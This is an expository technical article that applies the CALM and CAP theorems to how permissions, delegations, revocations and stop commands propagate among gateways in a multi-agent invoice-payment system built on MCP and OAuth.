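# Which permission and shutdown operations in multi-agent AI systems need coordination, according to the CALM theorem

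## How agents are authorised and stopped, and what CALM says

The CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") is about distributed computing, in which programs run on several machines at once. It separates problems that the machines can solve consistently while each works at its own pace from problems that require them to wait for one another. The theorem came out of database research in 2010 and was first applied to data storage and network protocols.

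Multi-agent AI systems are distributed programs. Several agents, each a program in which a language model chooses the next action, divide up a task and carry it out with tools that let them do things such as read files, send mail and move money. People control the agents largely through permissions and stop commands, which are records and messages that have to reach the machines where the agents act. Messages take time and sometimes never arrive. Some controls may still work under these conditions, but others may work only if the machines agree before any agent acts. CALM offers a test for telling which controls need that agreement.

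### A small deployment

Suppose a company uses agents to settle its suppliers' invoices. A clerk gives the task to an orchestrator, an agent that divides it between two sub-agents. Sub-agent A reads the invoices and writes to suppliers about errors, and sub-agent B makes the payments. Each of their tool calls goes through one of three gateways, for files, mail or payments, which checks the agent's permission before the call takes effect. A separate service, the authority, issues and withdraws permissions.

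The authority starts with a grant, a record that permits an agent to perform certain actions. This grant allows the orchestrator to read the invoice folder, write to suppliers and pay invoices of up to €5,000. The orchestrator then delegates, or passes on, some of its permissions. It allows A to read the folder and write to suppliers, and B to pay invoices.

To pay invoice 117, B sends the payment gateway a request with a token, a string that stands for the grant. If the token is valid, the gateway instructs the bank. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools, works in much the same way. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but where a system uses it over the web, the client (here B) must send its token with every request, and the server (here the gateway) must check that the token was meant for that server. The server refuses a request if the token is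 invalid or expired. It also refuses if a valid token has too few permissions, but then it should list the permissions the call requires, and the agent can ask the authority for a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges as they proceed.

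How easily a token can be withdrawn depends on how the gateway checks it. MCP builds on OAuth, the usual framework for authorisation on the web, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. A token can be self-contained, so that the gateway can check it without contacting the authority, or it can be a handle that points to data at the authority, which the gateway must then contact every time an agent presents the token. Self-contained tokens keep working when the authority is out of reach, which is convenient but makes them harder to withdraw.

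Delay does little harm when the authority is only granting permissions. If B's new token arrives late, invoice 117 goes unpaid for another second or two and B tries again.

The clerk now notices that B has paid one supplier twice, and tells the authority to withdraw B's payment permission. The authority sends the gateways a revocation, a record that withdraws an earlier grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues define revocation as immediate, but they add that in practice there could be a propagation delay, during which some servers have received the revocation and others have not. The authority sends the revocation at 10:00:00. The file and mail gateways receive it within a second, but a failed network link delays the message to the payment gateway. At 10:00:03 B presents its self-contained token for invoice 118, and the payment gateway checks that the token is valid and pays. B was using a stale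 permission, one that a gateway or agent still accepts after its revocation. The payment is an effect, a change in the outside world that no later message can undo.

Delegation makes the path longer. If the clerk revokes the orchestrator's grant instead, B's permission should end too. Under the OAuth standard, an authority that revokes a refresh token (a long-lived token that a client exchanges for new access tokens) should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same grant, but only if it supports revoking access tokens. Otherwise, those tokens keep working for a while. Short-lived tokens limit the damage. A permission that expires at a set time unless renewed is a lease, and with a five-minute lease B could keep paying for about five minutes at most.

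A stop command instead goes from the clerk to the orchestrator and then to A and B, which each cancel their open tool calls. Any of these messages can arrive late or get lost. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) sets rules for the last step, but they guarantee rather little. A cancellation message names the request to cancel and may give a reason. It is "fire and forget", so the sender gets no acknowledgement, and it may arrive after the server has finished the work and sent its response. The server should stop the work, but it may ignore the message if it has no record of the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel. If the server does stop, it should send no response, and the client should disregard any response that arrives afterwards. If B sends a cancellation for the payment of invoice 119 and then receives nothing, it cannot tell whether the gateway stopped the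 payment or the payment went through and the response got lost.

According to the *Cancellation* page of the MCP Ruby SDK, a library for building MCP clients and servers, cancellation is cooperative. The library does not forcibly end a running tool, so a long-running tool has to check periodically whether it has been cancelled. The SDK can also send a request and its cancellation over separate web connections, so the cancellation may arrive first. The server may then discard the cancellation because it refers to an unknown request, and carry out the request when it arrives. For calls over the web, the 2026 version of the protocol treats a closed connection as a cancellation, so a network fault on the client's side can stop work that nobody wanted to stop.

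### What it costs to wait

One remedy is for the authority to send the revocation to all three gateways and wait for each to reply that it will refuse B's payments from now on. The authority tells the clerk that the revocation is complete only after all three have replied. This is a barrier, in which participants wait until every member of a required set has reported. It requires the authority to have a roster, which is a complete list of the participants that the operation must reach. A barrier is one form of coordination, which is communication or waiting that participants use to rule out conflicting decisions before acting.

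Coordination takes time because participants must wait for the slowest one. In *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro (2020) put the delay of agreement protocols in worldwide databases such as Google's Spanner at 10 to 100 milliseconds. On a single computer with many processors, coordination can take up a larger share of the running time. They cite measurements in which key-value stores, simple databases that look up a value by name, spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination. Anna, a store built to avoid coordination, ran more than a hundred times faster. A delay of milliseconds will often matter less for agents, since one call to a language model commonly takes seconds. It would mainly slow a system that sought every gateway's agreement before every tool call.

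Partitions, periods in which some participants cannot exchange messages with others, are a more serious problem. If the payment gateway is cut off, the authority gets no reply and cannot tell whether the gateway is slow, has crashed, or is still paying invoices for B. The authority can either wait for as long as the partition lasts, leaving the clerk without confirmation, or report success without evidence. If tokens are only handles, the gateway has to choose instead. It can no longer ask the authority, so it must either refuse every payment, including those the clerk still wants, or continue with out-of-date information.

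Under Eric Brewer's CAP theorem, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that this limit applies to a system that must be able to run any program. Particular programs may avoid it. A program that coordinates will stall when its participants are on both sides of the partition, but one that never coordinates can continue on both sides and merge the results later. CALM identifies the problems that can be solved without coordination.

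### The theorem and its history

The theorem is short. Machines can solve a problem consistently and without coordination exactly when the problem is monotone, meaning that further input only ever adds to the answer. Write J for the set of facts received so far and Q(J) for the set of answers that follow from them. Then Q is monotone when, for all sets of facts J and J',

if J ⊆ J' then Q(J) ⊆ Q(J').

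That is, if J' contains every fact in J, every answer drawn from J can also be drawn from J'. A machine that has received only some of the facts can therefore give out its answers at once, because later facts may add answers but won't make the earlier ones wrong.

"Consistently" here means only that the final answers are the same whatever the order and delay of the messages. Hellerstein and Alvaro say explicitly that this doesn't guarantee that someone who reads a record gets its latest version. That is a large omission for revocation, because the payment at 10:00:03 went wrong for lack of the latest version.

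Hellerstein (2010) proposed CALM as a conjecture in *The Declarative Imperative*, the extended version of an invited lecture to database theorists. The conjecture drew on a Berkeley group's seven years of writing network protocols and distributed systems in variants of Datalog, a query language made up of logical rules. Rules without negation or counting needed no coordination, but rules with either generally needed a global barrier, because a machine cannot announce a total or declare something absent while relevant facts may still be on their way. Hellerstein conjectured that a program can reach eventual consistency (the machines agree once the system settles) without coordination if and only if it can be expressed in monotone Datalog. He acknowledged that a proper treatment would need precise definitions of coordination and other terms.

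Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010) supplied definitions and a proof in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*. Their model is a network of relational transducers, which are machines that run the same program and each have a small relational database. At each step, a machine reads at most one message, queries its database, updates its memory, sends messages to its neighbours and may output answers, which it can never retract. Messages may arrive in any order, but all of them eventually arrive. A network is consistent if every such run gives the same output, however the input facts are initially distributed across the machines.

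Coordination was harder to define, because nearly all distributed programs send messages, and many of those messages only move data to the machine that needs it. Ameloot and colleagues therefore call a program coordination-free if, for every input, there is some way of placing the facts on the machines that lets them produce the whole answer without reading any messages. Their example of a program that fails this test checks whether a set is empty. Wherever the facts are placed, no machine can output "empty" until all the others have reported that they hold nothing, and it needs a list of the other machines to determine when all have reported.

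The first half of the proof shows that a monotone query Q can be computed without coordination. Each machine forwards the facts it has, keeps applying Q to everything it has received, and outputs the result. Because Q is monotone, none of these outputs is wrong, and the answer is complete once all the facts have arrived. The second half shows that any query computed by a coordination-free program is monotone. If such a program computes Q, and t is an answer that follows from the facts J, then by definition there is a placement of J under which some machine v outputs t before reading any message. If the input is enlarged to J' and all the additional facts are put on a different machine, v still holds the same facts and can still output t. Because the program is consistent, every run on J' must then output t, so t belongs to Q(J'). This holds for any t in Q(J), so Q(J) ⊆ Q(J') and Q is monotone.

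The proof also corrected the conjecture, whose Datalog version is false if taken literally because Datalog cannot express some monotone queries. Ameloot and colleagues found that the monotone queries are exactly those that machines can compute without using their own names or the list of all machines in the network. A monotone operation in the invoice deployment therefore needs no list of agents, which matters when orchestrators create and dismiss sub-agents as they work.

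Li and Lee have since proved the theorem in a second model, in which several copies of an object take in inputs, merge their states and answer queries (*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, 2025). Hellerstein notes that people had been invoking the theorem far more broadly than the original proof allowed. He generalises it to any ordered inputs and outputs (*Complete CALM*, 2026).

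### One graph, two questions

Hellerstein and Alvaro explain the difference between monotone and non-monotone problems with two old distributed computing tasks, deadlock detection and garbage collection. Both involve looking for paths in a graph. A small example from Li and Lee is a graph with four nodes and six arrows: 1→2, 1→3, 3→1, 3→4, 4→1 and 4→2. Suppose three machines divide the arrows by starting node, so that M1 holds those from node 1, M2 those from node 3, and M3 those from node 4. Every machine has the list of the four nodes, and the machines send each other copies of their arrows.

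Deadlock detection uses a graph in which the nodes are processes, and an arrow 1→3 means that process 3 cannot continue until process 1 releases a lock. Processes on a loop block one another permanently, so the task is to find every arrow that lies on a loop.

In garbage collection, the nodes are objects in a computer's memory, and an arrow 1→3 means that object 1 refers to object 3. Node 1 is the root, where the running program starts. An object is garbage if no path leads to it from the root, and the collector may then free its memory. The table shows M3 as it receives the other machines' arrows.

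| Arrow that M3 receives | Deadlock: arrows on a loop | Garbage: objects with no path from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1→2 | none | 3, 4 |
| 1→3 | none | 4 |
| 3→4 | 1→3, 3→4, 4→1 | none |
| 3→1 | 1→3, 3→1, 3→4, 4→1 | none |

The deadlock column only grows. When 3→4 arrives, M3 can report a deadlock among processes 1, 3 and 4 without checking whether more arrows are coming, because no new arrow can break an existing loop. The report also depends on the old arrows remaining. Hellerstein and Alvaro justify this assumption by noting that processes on a loop cannot make progress, so their arrows persist. If an operator killed process 3, its arrows would disappear, the input would shrink, and the condition J ⊆ J' would no longer hold.

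The garbage column shrinks. If M3 had acted on its first answer, it would have freed three objects that were all in use. The complete graph contains no garbage, but M3 can establish that only by making sure it has received every arrow. It therefore has to hear from M1 and M2, and would have to hear even from a machine with no arrows to report, because silence might just mean a slow network. So M3 needs a barrier and a roster of the machines it must wait for.

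Deadlock detection and garbage collection differ by a single negation. A deadlock exists if there is a path from a node back to itself, and an object is garbage if there is no path to it from the root. Later messages don't invalidate evidence that a path exists, but they may reveal a path to an object that had been judged garbage.

A monotone program does not always answer quickly. Li and Lee describe a garbage collector that outputs nothing until a special end marker and all the arrows before it have arrived, then outputs the true list. Its output never shrinks, so it counts as monotone, but it waits as long as any barrier would. They conclude that the theorem by itself does not cover timing.

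### Where revocation seems to belong

At first sight, revocation seems to need coordination for the same reason as garbage collection. B may pay if the authority has granted B the permission and has not revoked it, and this "not" is the same kind of negation that makes the collector wait. In database terms, the permissions in force are the set of grants minus the set of revocations, and set difference is the only non-monotone operator in relational algebra, the standard set of operations for querying a database. Adding a revocation of B's permission to the input removes the answer "B may pay".

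The order of messages can matter too. Suppose each gateway keeps a switch for B that a grant turns on and a revocation turns off. A gateway that receives the grant and then the revocation ends with the switch off, but one that receives them in the reverse order ends with it on, and it stays on.

Hellerstein and Alvaro discuss this difficulty using the example of Amazon's shopping cart, where a customer's additions and deletions may reach different servers in different orders. A common technique is to keep added items in one set and deleted items in another, and never remove anything from either. Because both sets only grow, the servers can process additions and deletions without coordinating. They must still coordinate at checkout, when the items that were added but not deleted become the customer's order.

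Revocations, like deletions, can be recorded in a set that only grows. But each time a gateway allows a payment, it acts on the grants that have not been revoked at that moment, and the payment can't be undone. Does revocation need a coordination barrier, since it takes a permission away?

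## What has been proved about monotone specifications and commitments

The original theorem can't settle this question alone because it covers database queries, whose answers are sets of facts. It counts a later answer as compatible with an earlier one only if the later answer keeps every fact in the earlier one. Controls on agents give other kinds of answer. A gateway allows or refuses a payment, and an authority reports that a revocation is pending or complete. Whether "complete" contradicts an earlier "pending" or adds to it depends on what the designer meant by "pending". Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* makes the choice of which later answers are compatible with earlier ones part of the problem's definition.

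### Specifications as tables

Hellerstein describes a problem by a specification, which is a table of permitted pairs of inputs and outputs. A row (i, o) means that a system that has received input i may give output o. The designer also supplies an input order and an output order. Under the input order, one input extends another if it contains everything in the other. The output order is the designer's rule for when one output extends or contradicts another. Nobody can take back an output, so users can see a contradiction when a later output doesn't extend an earlier one.

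In the simplest case the table has exactly one output f(i) for each input i. If i ≤ j means that j extends i, such a specification is monotone when, for all inputs i and j,

if i ≤ j then f(i) ≤ f(j).

The monotone queries of the original theorem are the special case in which inputs and outputs are sets of facts and the order ≤ is set inclusion (⊆). The definition doesn't depend on a programming language or protocol, so a designer can check whether a specification is monotone before anyone writes the software.

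### An election with three voters

Hellerstein's running example is an election. Three voters each choose candidate a or b, and a registrar collects the ballots and announces the result. The input ab_ means the first voter chose a, the second chose b, and the third ballot has not arrived. A candidate wins with two votes. Until then, the registrar outputs ⊥.

If ⊥ means "no winner yet", the designer places it below both a and b in the output order, so that a and b each extend ⊥ but neither extends the other. This specification is monotone. At ab_, the registrar can announce ⊥, because the final result will extend it however the third voter votes. At aa_, the registrar can announce a immediately, because the last ballot cannot change the result.

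Now suppose ⊥ means "nobody has won" and people will act on it as a final result, perhaps by calling a new election. The designer must then use the equality order, in which an output extends only itself. The rows of the table stay the same, but the specification is no longer monotone, because the input aba extends ab_ while its output, a, does not extend ⊥, the output for ab_.

A run is a sequence of events in which a system receives inputs and gives outputs. At each point in a run, some rows of the table are still possible. Receiving an input removes every row whose input doesn't extend it, and giving an output removes every row whose output doesn't extend it. Three rows are left at ab_, and announcing ⊥ affects them as follows.

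| Ballots | Result | If ⊥ means "no winner yet" | If ⊥ means "nobody has won" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab_ | ⊥ | remains | remains |
| aba | a | remains | removed |
| abb | b | remains | removed |

If a second registrar has received aba and announces a, the two registrars can still agree under the first meaning of ⊥, but they can never agree under the equality order, because no output in that order extends both ⊥ and a.

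Hellerstein calls runs consistent if any finite number of them can always be brought to a common state at every input that extends all their current inputs. By his Functional CALM theorem, if a specification is a table with one output f(i) for each input i, its runs are consistent exactly when the specification is monotone. In the proof, several runs can reach a common state at an input j exactly when some row for j remains possible in all of them. The only row for j is (j, f(j)), which remains possible in a run if f(j) extends everything the run has announced. Monotonicity guarantees this because each announcement was f(i) for some i ≤ j. If the specification is not monotone, there are inputs i ≤ k for which f(k) does not extend f(i). One run can then announce f(i) while another receives k and announces f(k), and no row for k remains possible in both.

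Li and Lee prove a counterpart of this theorem for replicated objects, with sets as inputs and any ordering relation on the outputs. They call an implementation coordination-free if it gives the right answer however the inputs are ordered, repeated and distributed, and if an answer based on part of the input never contradicts the answer based on all of it. Their model separates the state that the copies hold from the answers that users receive. They prove that copies with the same inputs always reach the same state if and only if adding an input directly has the same effect as merging it in, and the order, grouping and repetition of merges make no difference. Answers can still be unsafe to act on early when these conditions hold. Li and Lee implement deadlock detection and garbage collection with the same states and merges but different queries, and only the deadlock answers are safe to act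 on early. By the same reasoning, copies of a permission database can converge while a gateway acts on an answer that the next message contradicts.

### Commitments

A registrar who announces ⊥ as a final result makes a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome that no remaining outcome includes. In Hellerstein's formal definition, a commitment leaves the current input unchanged and removes at least one row from the table. If it removes a row (k, x), no remaining row for input k may have an output that extends x. Announcing "nobody has won" at ab_ is a commitment because it removes (aba, a) and leaves no row for aba.

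Systems can also make commitments that their specifications don't require. Under the "no winner yet" meaning, a registrar might announce ⊥ at ab_ and then close the polls. Closing the polls removes the rows for aba and abb, which the announcement had left possible.

A different mechanism cannot remove a commitment that the specification requires. Hellerstein proves that deleting all of a system's own separate commitment steps from a run leaves a run that the specification permits, with the same inputs and outputs. Those outputs still need the same commitments. Locks, timestamps and votes therefore differ in when and how they settle a matter, but a system that uses any of them must settle it by the time it gives the output.

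### When several answers are acceptable

Many specifications permit more than one output for the same input. Let P(i) be the set of outputs permitted at i. Hellerstein counts such a specification as monotone if it satisfies Lifted Monotonicity:

for all i ≤ j and every finite, non-empty set X ⊆ P(i), some u in P(j) extends every output in X.

Lifted Monotonicity combines Relational Monotonicity and Directedness. Relational Monotonicity requires that, whenever the input grows, every previously permitted output has an extension permitted at the larger input. Directedness requires that any finite set of outputs permitted at the same input has a common extension also permitted at that input.

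A tool that traces network routes to a service satisfies both conditions. It may report any non-empty set of the routes from the computers it has traced so far, as long as the set includes the earlier stretches of each route in it. Two copies may report different sets, but the union is also a permitted report. A copy that has reported one route can no longer report only a different route, but it can still report both, so it has made no commitment.

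A database that must run two transactions, A and B, one after the other may output either [A, B] or [B, A]. No output extends both orders, so directedness fails even though the input never changes. If two servers choose different orders, nothing that arrives later can reconcile them. The version of *Complete CALM* that circulated earlier in 2026 required only Relational Monotonicity, a weaker test that the two orders pass on this input. A classification based on that earlier definition may therefore miss conflicts between equally acceptable answers.

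The main theorem, also called Complete CALM, is that the runs of a specification are consistent exactly when it satisfies Lifted Monotonicity. A designer can check this condition on the table, two rows at a time. For any rows (i₁, o₁) and (i₂, o₂) and any input j that extends both i₁ and i₂, there must be an output permitted at j that extends both o₁ and o₂. If every pair passes, so does every larger finite set, because one can keep replacing two rows with a row that extends both until only one is left. A single failing pair proves that some output needs a commitment. Hellerstein used AI tools to produce proofs of all the paper's mathematical arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

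The theorem also holds for participants that exchange messages. A message can bring a participant new input, but news of an output already given can't repair a conflict, because whether the participants can still be reconciled depends on the outputs they have given, regardless of who knows about them. To prevent a conflict, participants must communicate before they give their outputs.

### Three patterns that require a commitment

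Hellerstein finds three recurring patterns of non-monotonicity. In each, an output settles something that the input has left open.

Some outputs put concurrent events in order, meaning events whose order the input doesn't determine. The two transactions are an example, and so is total-order broadcast, in which every machine must deliver the same messages in the same sequence. If one machine delivers message a first and another delivers b first, delivering more messages can't make their sequences match. If the machines only have to deliver the same set of messages, in any order, they need no commitment.

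Other outputs require a choice among competing candidates. In consensus, participants propose different values and must all agree on one. If two participants each decide on their own proposal, no valid later output can include both decisions. Unique identifiers have the same problem. Two copies of a payroll database can each give employee number 7 to a different new employee. Each assignment is valid in its own copy, but the merged database has two employees with the same number. The problem remains even if the specification permits up to k decisions, because k + 1 participants that each decide on a different value will violate it.

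The remaining pattern is to block an input before it arrives, as the registrar does by closing the polls. In a variant of the election that Hellerstein considers, the registrar reports which ballots have been accepted and which blocked. Accepting a ballot on arrival only reports evidence. Declaring in advance that the third voter's ballot will not count makes a claim about an input nobody has seen, and this conflicts with the permitted outcome in which the ballot arrives and the registrar accepts it. Once every voter on a fixed list has voted, closing the polls blocks nothing. The shopping cart also fits this pattern, because a final answer that an item is in the cart blocks any deletion still on its way. In the same way, a final answer that a permission is in force blocks a revocation still on its way.

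### Decisions with a single owner

A commitment can be made without a barrier. To prevent conflicting choices, the designer can either have the participants coordinate before anyone chooses or allow only one participant to make the choice. In the second case, that participant can decide without consulting the others.

A ballot is a commitment, because a voter who chooses a rules out every outcome in which that voter chose b. Nobody else can cast that ballot, so the voter can commit without coordinating. In a database that divides its records among several machines, the machine that owns a record can likewise decide alone the order of two transactions on it. But if both transactions touch two records with different owners, the owners might choose opposite orders, so they have to agree. The same would be true of agents. Two payment agents that could each claim invoice 120 would have to agree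 first, but an orchestrator with the sole right to assign invoices could pick one of them itself.

Giving a decision a single owner prevents rival decisions, but inputs can still arrive after the owner has decided. In Hellerstein's model, a specification with a single owner can stay consistent through a partition only if every output the owner may give still has a permitted extension at every later input. Naming one of two eligible leaders meets this condition as long as both remain eligible. Announcing "nobody has won" at ab_ fails it because the third ballot may still arrive. A sole registrar can make the announcement without consulting anyone, but if that ballot arrives, the registrar must either refuse it or contradict the announcement.

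An owner can also crash, and another must then replace it. Consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft use increasing numbers, called epochs, to distinguish the current leader from earlier ones. Within an epoch, only the leader may choose the next entry in a shared log. Once the leader and the rule for choosing a successor are settled, the protocol only has to collect and report votes and certified decisions. This evidence only accumulates, so reporting it needs no further commitment. If the rule for choosing a successor were left open, choosing among rival successors would also be a commitment.

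Such a log can remove the need for commitments in the rest of the system. A replicated database that lets users overwrite values is not monotone, and its copies can diverge. If it takes all its commands from the log, it needs no commitments of its own, because the log already fixes their order and a longer log adds responses without changing earlier ones. Hellerstein points out that locks in the database would then add only overhead.

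Conversely, a barrier need not involve a new commitment. In two-phase commit, a standard protocol for transactions that span several machines, a coordinator asks every machine whether it is prepared and waits for all the replies. Each reply reports a commitment the machine has already made, and the coordinator only detects whether all the machines are prepared, which is a monotone decision. If the coordinator aborts before the last reply arrives, the abort is a new commitment. A single coordinator can make it alone, but if several copies share the job, they must agree on it.

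### What a partition costs

Hellerstein and Alvaro claimed informally that the limit in the CAP theorem does not apply to monotone programs, and the Complete CAP theorem makes this claim precise. It separates the outputs that participants may give from the conclusions that an observer can draw by combining them. Let E be the set of rows whose outputs participants may give. Availability means that each participant can give every output in E that its state permits, without hearing from the other side of the partition. Partition Consistency means that whatever the two sides announce, they can still reach a common state at every input that extends both sides' inputs.

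A system can have both properties exactly when, for every finite set of rows in E whose inputs have a common extension j, the outputs also have a common extension that is permitted at j. If E is the whole table, this condition is Lifted Monotonicity. In the proof that the condition is necessary, each row is on its own side of the partition. Availability allows each participant to announce its output, and Partition Consistency then requires one output that extends them all.

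The condition fails in the classic proof of the CAP theorem, by Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch. A network partition separates two machines, p and q, which both hold a copy of a value v₀. A client writes a new value at p, and p acknowledges the write. Another client then reads from q, which has not received the new value and returns v₀. If the specification requires a read to return the latest completed write, no permitted outcome includes both p's acknowledgment and q's response.

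The designer must then either make some output wait until the other side of the partition can be reached, which reduces availability, or let a participant give the output anyway and risk a contradiction that nobody can repair. Hellerstein proves that no mechanism avoids this choice, even with coordination within each side. Single ownership helps when a decision's owner can still act. Voters on both sides can cast their ballots, since ballots from different voters never conflict, but anyone who depends on a decision by an owner on the other side has to wait.

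In 2013 Peter Bailis and colleagues, including Hellerstein, classified database guarantees by whether servers can maintain them during a partition. Complete CAP reproduces their classification and exposes an error in their algorithm for "read committed", one of the weaker guarantees. The algorithm let a transaction read a version with a later timestamp than its own and then overwrite it, which creates a circular order that the guarantee forbids.

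How useful availability is depends on what counts as an answer. If "not yet" counts, a system that returns "not yet" forever is available. Hellerstein therefore extends the theorem to specifications that also define which outputs count as a response to a request.

### Three meanings of coordination

These results don't all use "coordination" in the same sense. Ameloot and colleagues call a program coordination-free if the facts can be placed so that no machine needs to read a message. A program that waits for unnecessary messages can fail this test even when its query is monotone. One of their example programs only has to output the facts it holds, but on any network with several machines it first waits for a "ping" message.

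*Distributed Consistency Beyond Queries* (Baccaert and Ketsman, 2023) extended CALM to problems that permit several answers. In Hellerstein's account, a problem needs coordination in their sense if machines cannot solve it without a list of all the machines in the network. Baccaert and Ketsman assume that the input is complete when the run starts, and they judge only the final output. Hellerstein instead lets the input arrive over time, judges every output along the way, and asks whether the specification requires a commitment.

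The definitions classify leader election differently when every participant has a list of the participants. Without the list, two groups that have not heard from each other can elect different leaders, and electing a single leader needs coordination for Baccaert and Ketsman and a commitment for Hellerstein. Now suppose everyone has the list and the candidate with the largest identifier is to win. Hellerstein treats the list as part of the input. Each participant outputs ⊥, meaning "no leader yet", until everyone on the list has reported whether they are a candidate, and then outputs the winner. No later input changes that result, so the specification is monotone and needs no commitment. Baccaert and Ketsman still classify leader election as needing coordination, because machines cannot solve it without the list. It also needs coordination under the definition of Ameloot and colleagues, if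 one treats it as a query that returns the candidate with the largest identifier, since adding a candidate with a larger identifier changes the answer.

This election involves coordination in the ordinary sense of the word. Each participant waits at a barrier for reports from all the others on the roster, and one that is cut off from any other waits until the partition ends. The election passes Hellerstein's test because the designer has included the roster in the input and made "no leader yet" the output for any participant still waiting. An operation that needs no commitment may therefore still require waiting.

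The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the task is to pair up items, and any set of pairs is acceptable as long as no item appears twice. Baccaert and Ketsman assume that each item starts at one participant, so the two sides of a partition never hold the same item, and their pairs can always be combined without repeating one. The task needs no coordination under their definition. Hellerstein allows the same item to reach both sides, which may then pair it with different items, so the task needs a commitment. For agents, the need for coordination would depend on whether the same job can reach two orchestrators.

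### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems bounds how long anything takes. Guaranteeing that gateways will refuse B's payments within five seconds of a revocation requires further assumptions about clocks and message delays.

The theorems also don't guarantee that participants ever reach a common state. Consistency means that such a state exists, but reaching it requires an algorithm, message delivery, and a proof that the algorithm finishes. In Hellerstein's example, every process waits for one designated process to write down its proposal, then adopts that proposal. The processes never decide on two different values, but if the designated process crashes before writing its proposal, the others wait forever. CALM also doesn't cover the well-known proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one process may crash, because that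 proof is about whether the protocol finishes.

Hellerstein also assumes that participants follow their programs. In his model, each participant has a strategy that determines which outputs, commitments and messages may come next, given what it has received and done so far. Single ownership of a decision works only if nobody else makes that decision. If a payment agent's instructions forbid it to claim invoices but its tools allow it to, the orchestrator is the sole owner of the decision to claim them only as long as the agent's language model follows those instructions.

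## Classifying grants, delegations and revocations

A system can store a revocation, report it, or act because it has received none. Only the action relies on something that a message still on its way could contradict. To see this, suppose that each participant in the invoice deployment keeps two sets. G contains the grants it has received, including delegations, and R contains the identifiers of the grants it knows someone has revoked. Participants add to both sets and never remove anything. One state extends another if both of its sets have at least the same contents:

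(G, R) ≤ (G', R') when G ⊆ G' and R ⊆ R'.

The simplest output is the pair (G, R) itself, which a gateway stores and forwards. Storing and forwarding records is monotone because the output is the same as the input, so it grows whenever the input grows. Gateways that exchange records take the union of their sets, so they end up with the same records whatever order the messages arrive in.

A gateway can also output R alone, as a list of revoked grants. Let g1 be the authority's grant to the orchestrator, and g2 the orchestrator's grant that allows B to pay invoices. R only grows, so "g2 is revoked" is a final answer as long as nobody can cancel a revocation. If the clerk wants B to pay invoices again, the authority has to issue a new grant, g9. Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein (2026), in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control*, also make each revocation refer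 to the identifier of a particular grant. (In local-first software, every device keeps its own copy of the data and uses it to decide what to permit.) Revoking grants by identifier also solves the problem of the on/off switch, which could end up on at one gateway and off at another. A gateway that receives the revocation of g2 before g2 itself still ends with g2 revoked, and g9 works whichever arrives first.

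To decide whether B may pay, however, a gateway needs the active grants:

A(G, R) = G \ R.

If G = {g1, g2} and R is empty, the active grants are g1 and g2. When the revocation of g2 arrives, R becomes {g2} and only g1 is active. The input has grown but the output has lost g2, so this query is not monotone. Hellerstein reaches the same result for a "two-phase set", which stores added and deleted items separately, as the shopping cart does. The query Add \ Del, the added items minus the deleted ones, can return an item whose deletion has not yet arrived. When the deletion arrives, it contradicts that earlier answer. Similarly, the payment gateway paid invoice 118 and then recorded the revocation of g2.

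Sending a revocation therefore needs no barrier. The authority can issue it alone, and each gateway can start refusing B's payments as soon as it receives the revocation. Protection is needed instead when a gateway makes a payment because it has no revocation on record.

Li and Feigenbaum made this point in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, nearly a decade before CALM. They argue that concluding a certificate (a signed record that ties a cryptographic key to information about its holder) is "not revoked" requires complete information about revocations. Nobody can deliver fully current information to everyone in a distributed system, so in practice people have to settle for recent information.

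### Reversing the output order

Whether the active set counts as monotone depends on the output order. Adding grants can only enlarge it, and adding revocations can only shrink it:

if G ⊆ G' then G \ R ⊆ G' \ R

if R ⊆ R' then G \ R' ⊆ G \ R.

If a larger set of active grants extends a smaller one, grants are monotone and revocations are not. A designer could reverse the order, so that an answer means "at most these grants are active". Revocations would then be monotone, but grants would not, because a new grant would make that answer false.

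When both grants and revocations arrive, the set of active grants may not be monotone under either order. Suppose the authority makes a routine reduction in an agent's permissions by replacing g2 with g9, which has a lower payment limit. The active payment grants change from {g2} to {g9}, and neither set contains the other.

The reversed order would not make payments safe even in a system that issues all its grants at the start and afterwards only revokes them. Knowing that at most these grants are active justifies refusing a request that has no grant, but not allowing one that does. Under the rule that Jacob and colleagues use, an action is authorised only if no valid revocation of its grant came before it or was concurrent with it. If B pays while the authority is revoking g2 elsewhere, the payment gateway first counts the payment as authorised and later has to count it as unauthorised,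 even though the active set has only shrunk.

A third order makes both kinds of record monotone. Each grant moves through the statuses "not received", "granted" and "revoked", and each status extends the ones before it. "Granted" then means only that someone issued the grant, which may since have been revoked. That is enough for a screen that shows the clerk what has happened so far, but not for a gateway that is about to pay. Hellerstein allows a designer to reorder values freely when they only pass between a system's internal stages. The order on outputs that reach the outside world is part of the system's guarantee to its users, so a designer who changes that order also changes the guarantee.

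### Allowed as of epoch 7

A gateway can give a final answer about an active grant if the answer says when it applied. Suppose the authority numbers its records by epoch, and let G₇ and R₇ be the sets of all grants and revocations it has issued by the end of epoch 7. "g2 is allowed as of epoch 7" means that g2 belongs to G₇ \ R₇. Once the authority closes epoch 7, neither set can change, so the statement stays true. If the authority revokes g2 in epoch 8, the list of such statements gets no epoch 8 entry for g2 but keeps the epoch 7 entry, so the list only grows.

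Closing an epoch is a commitment, which the authority can make alone because nobody else issues its records. The gateway also has to know that it has received every record in the epoch. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a technique for the shopping cart that would work here. The checkout message carries a manifest, a list of all the customer's earlier updates, and a server delays the checkout until it has processed them all. The record that closes an epoch could carry a similar list of grants and revocations.

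Li and Feigenbaum propose the same remedy for certificates, with times in place of epochs. They read a certificate as the statement that, at the time of issue, the issuer believed its contents to be true for a certain period. Later evidence that nobody has revoked the certificate moves this "fresh time" forward. Someone who relies on the certificate at time t, and who accepts information up to d old, checks that t falls in the validity period and that

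fresh time ≥ t − d.

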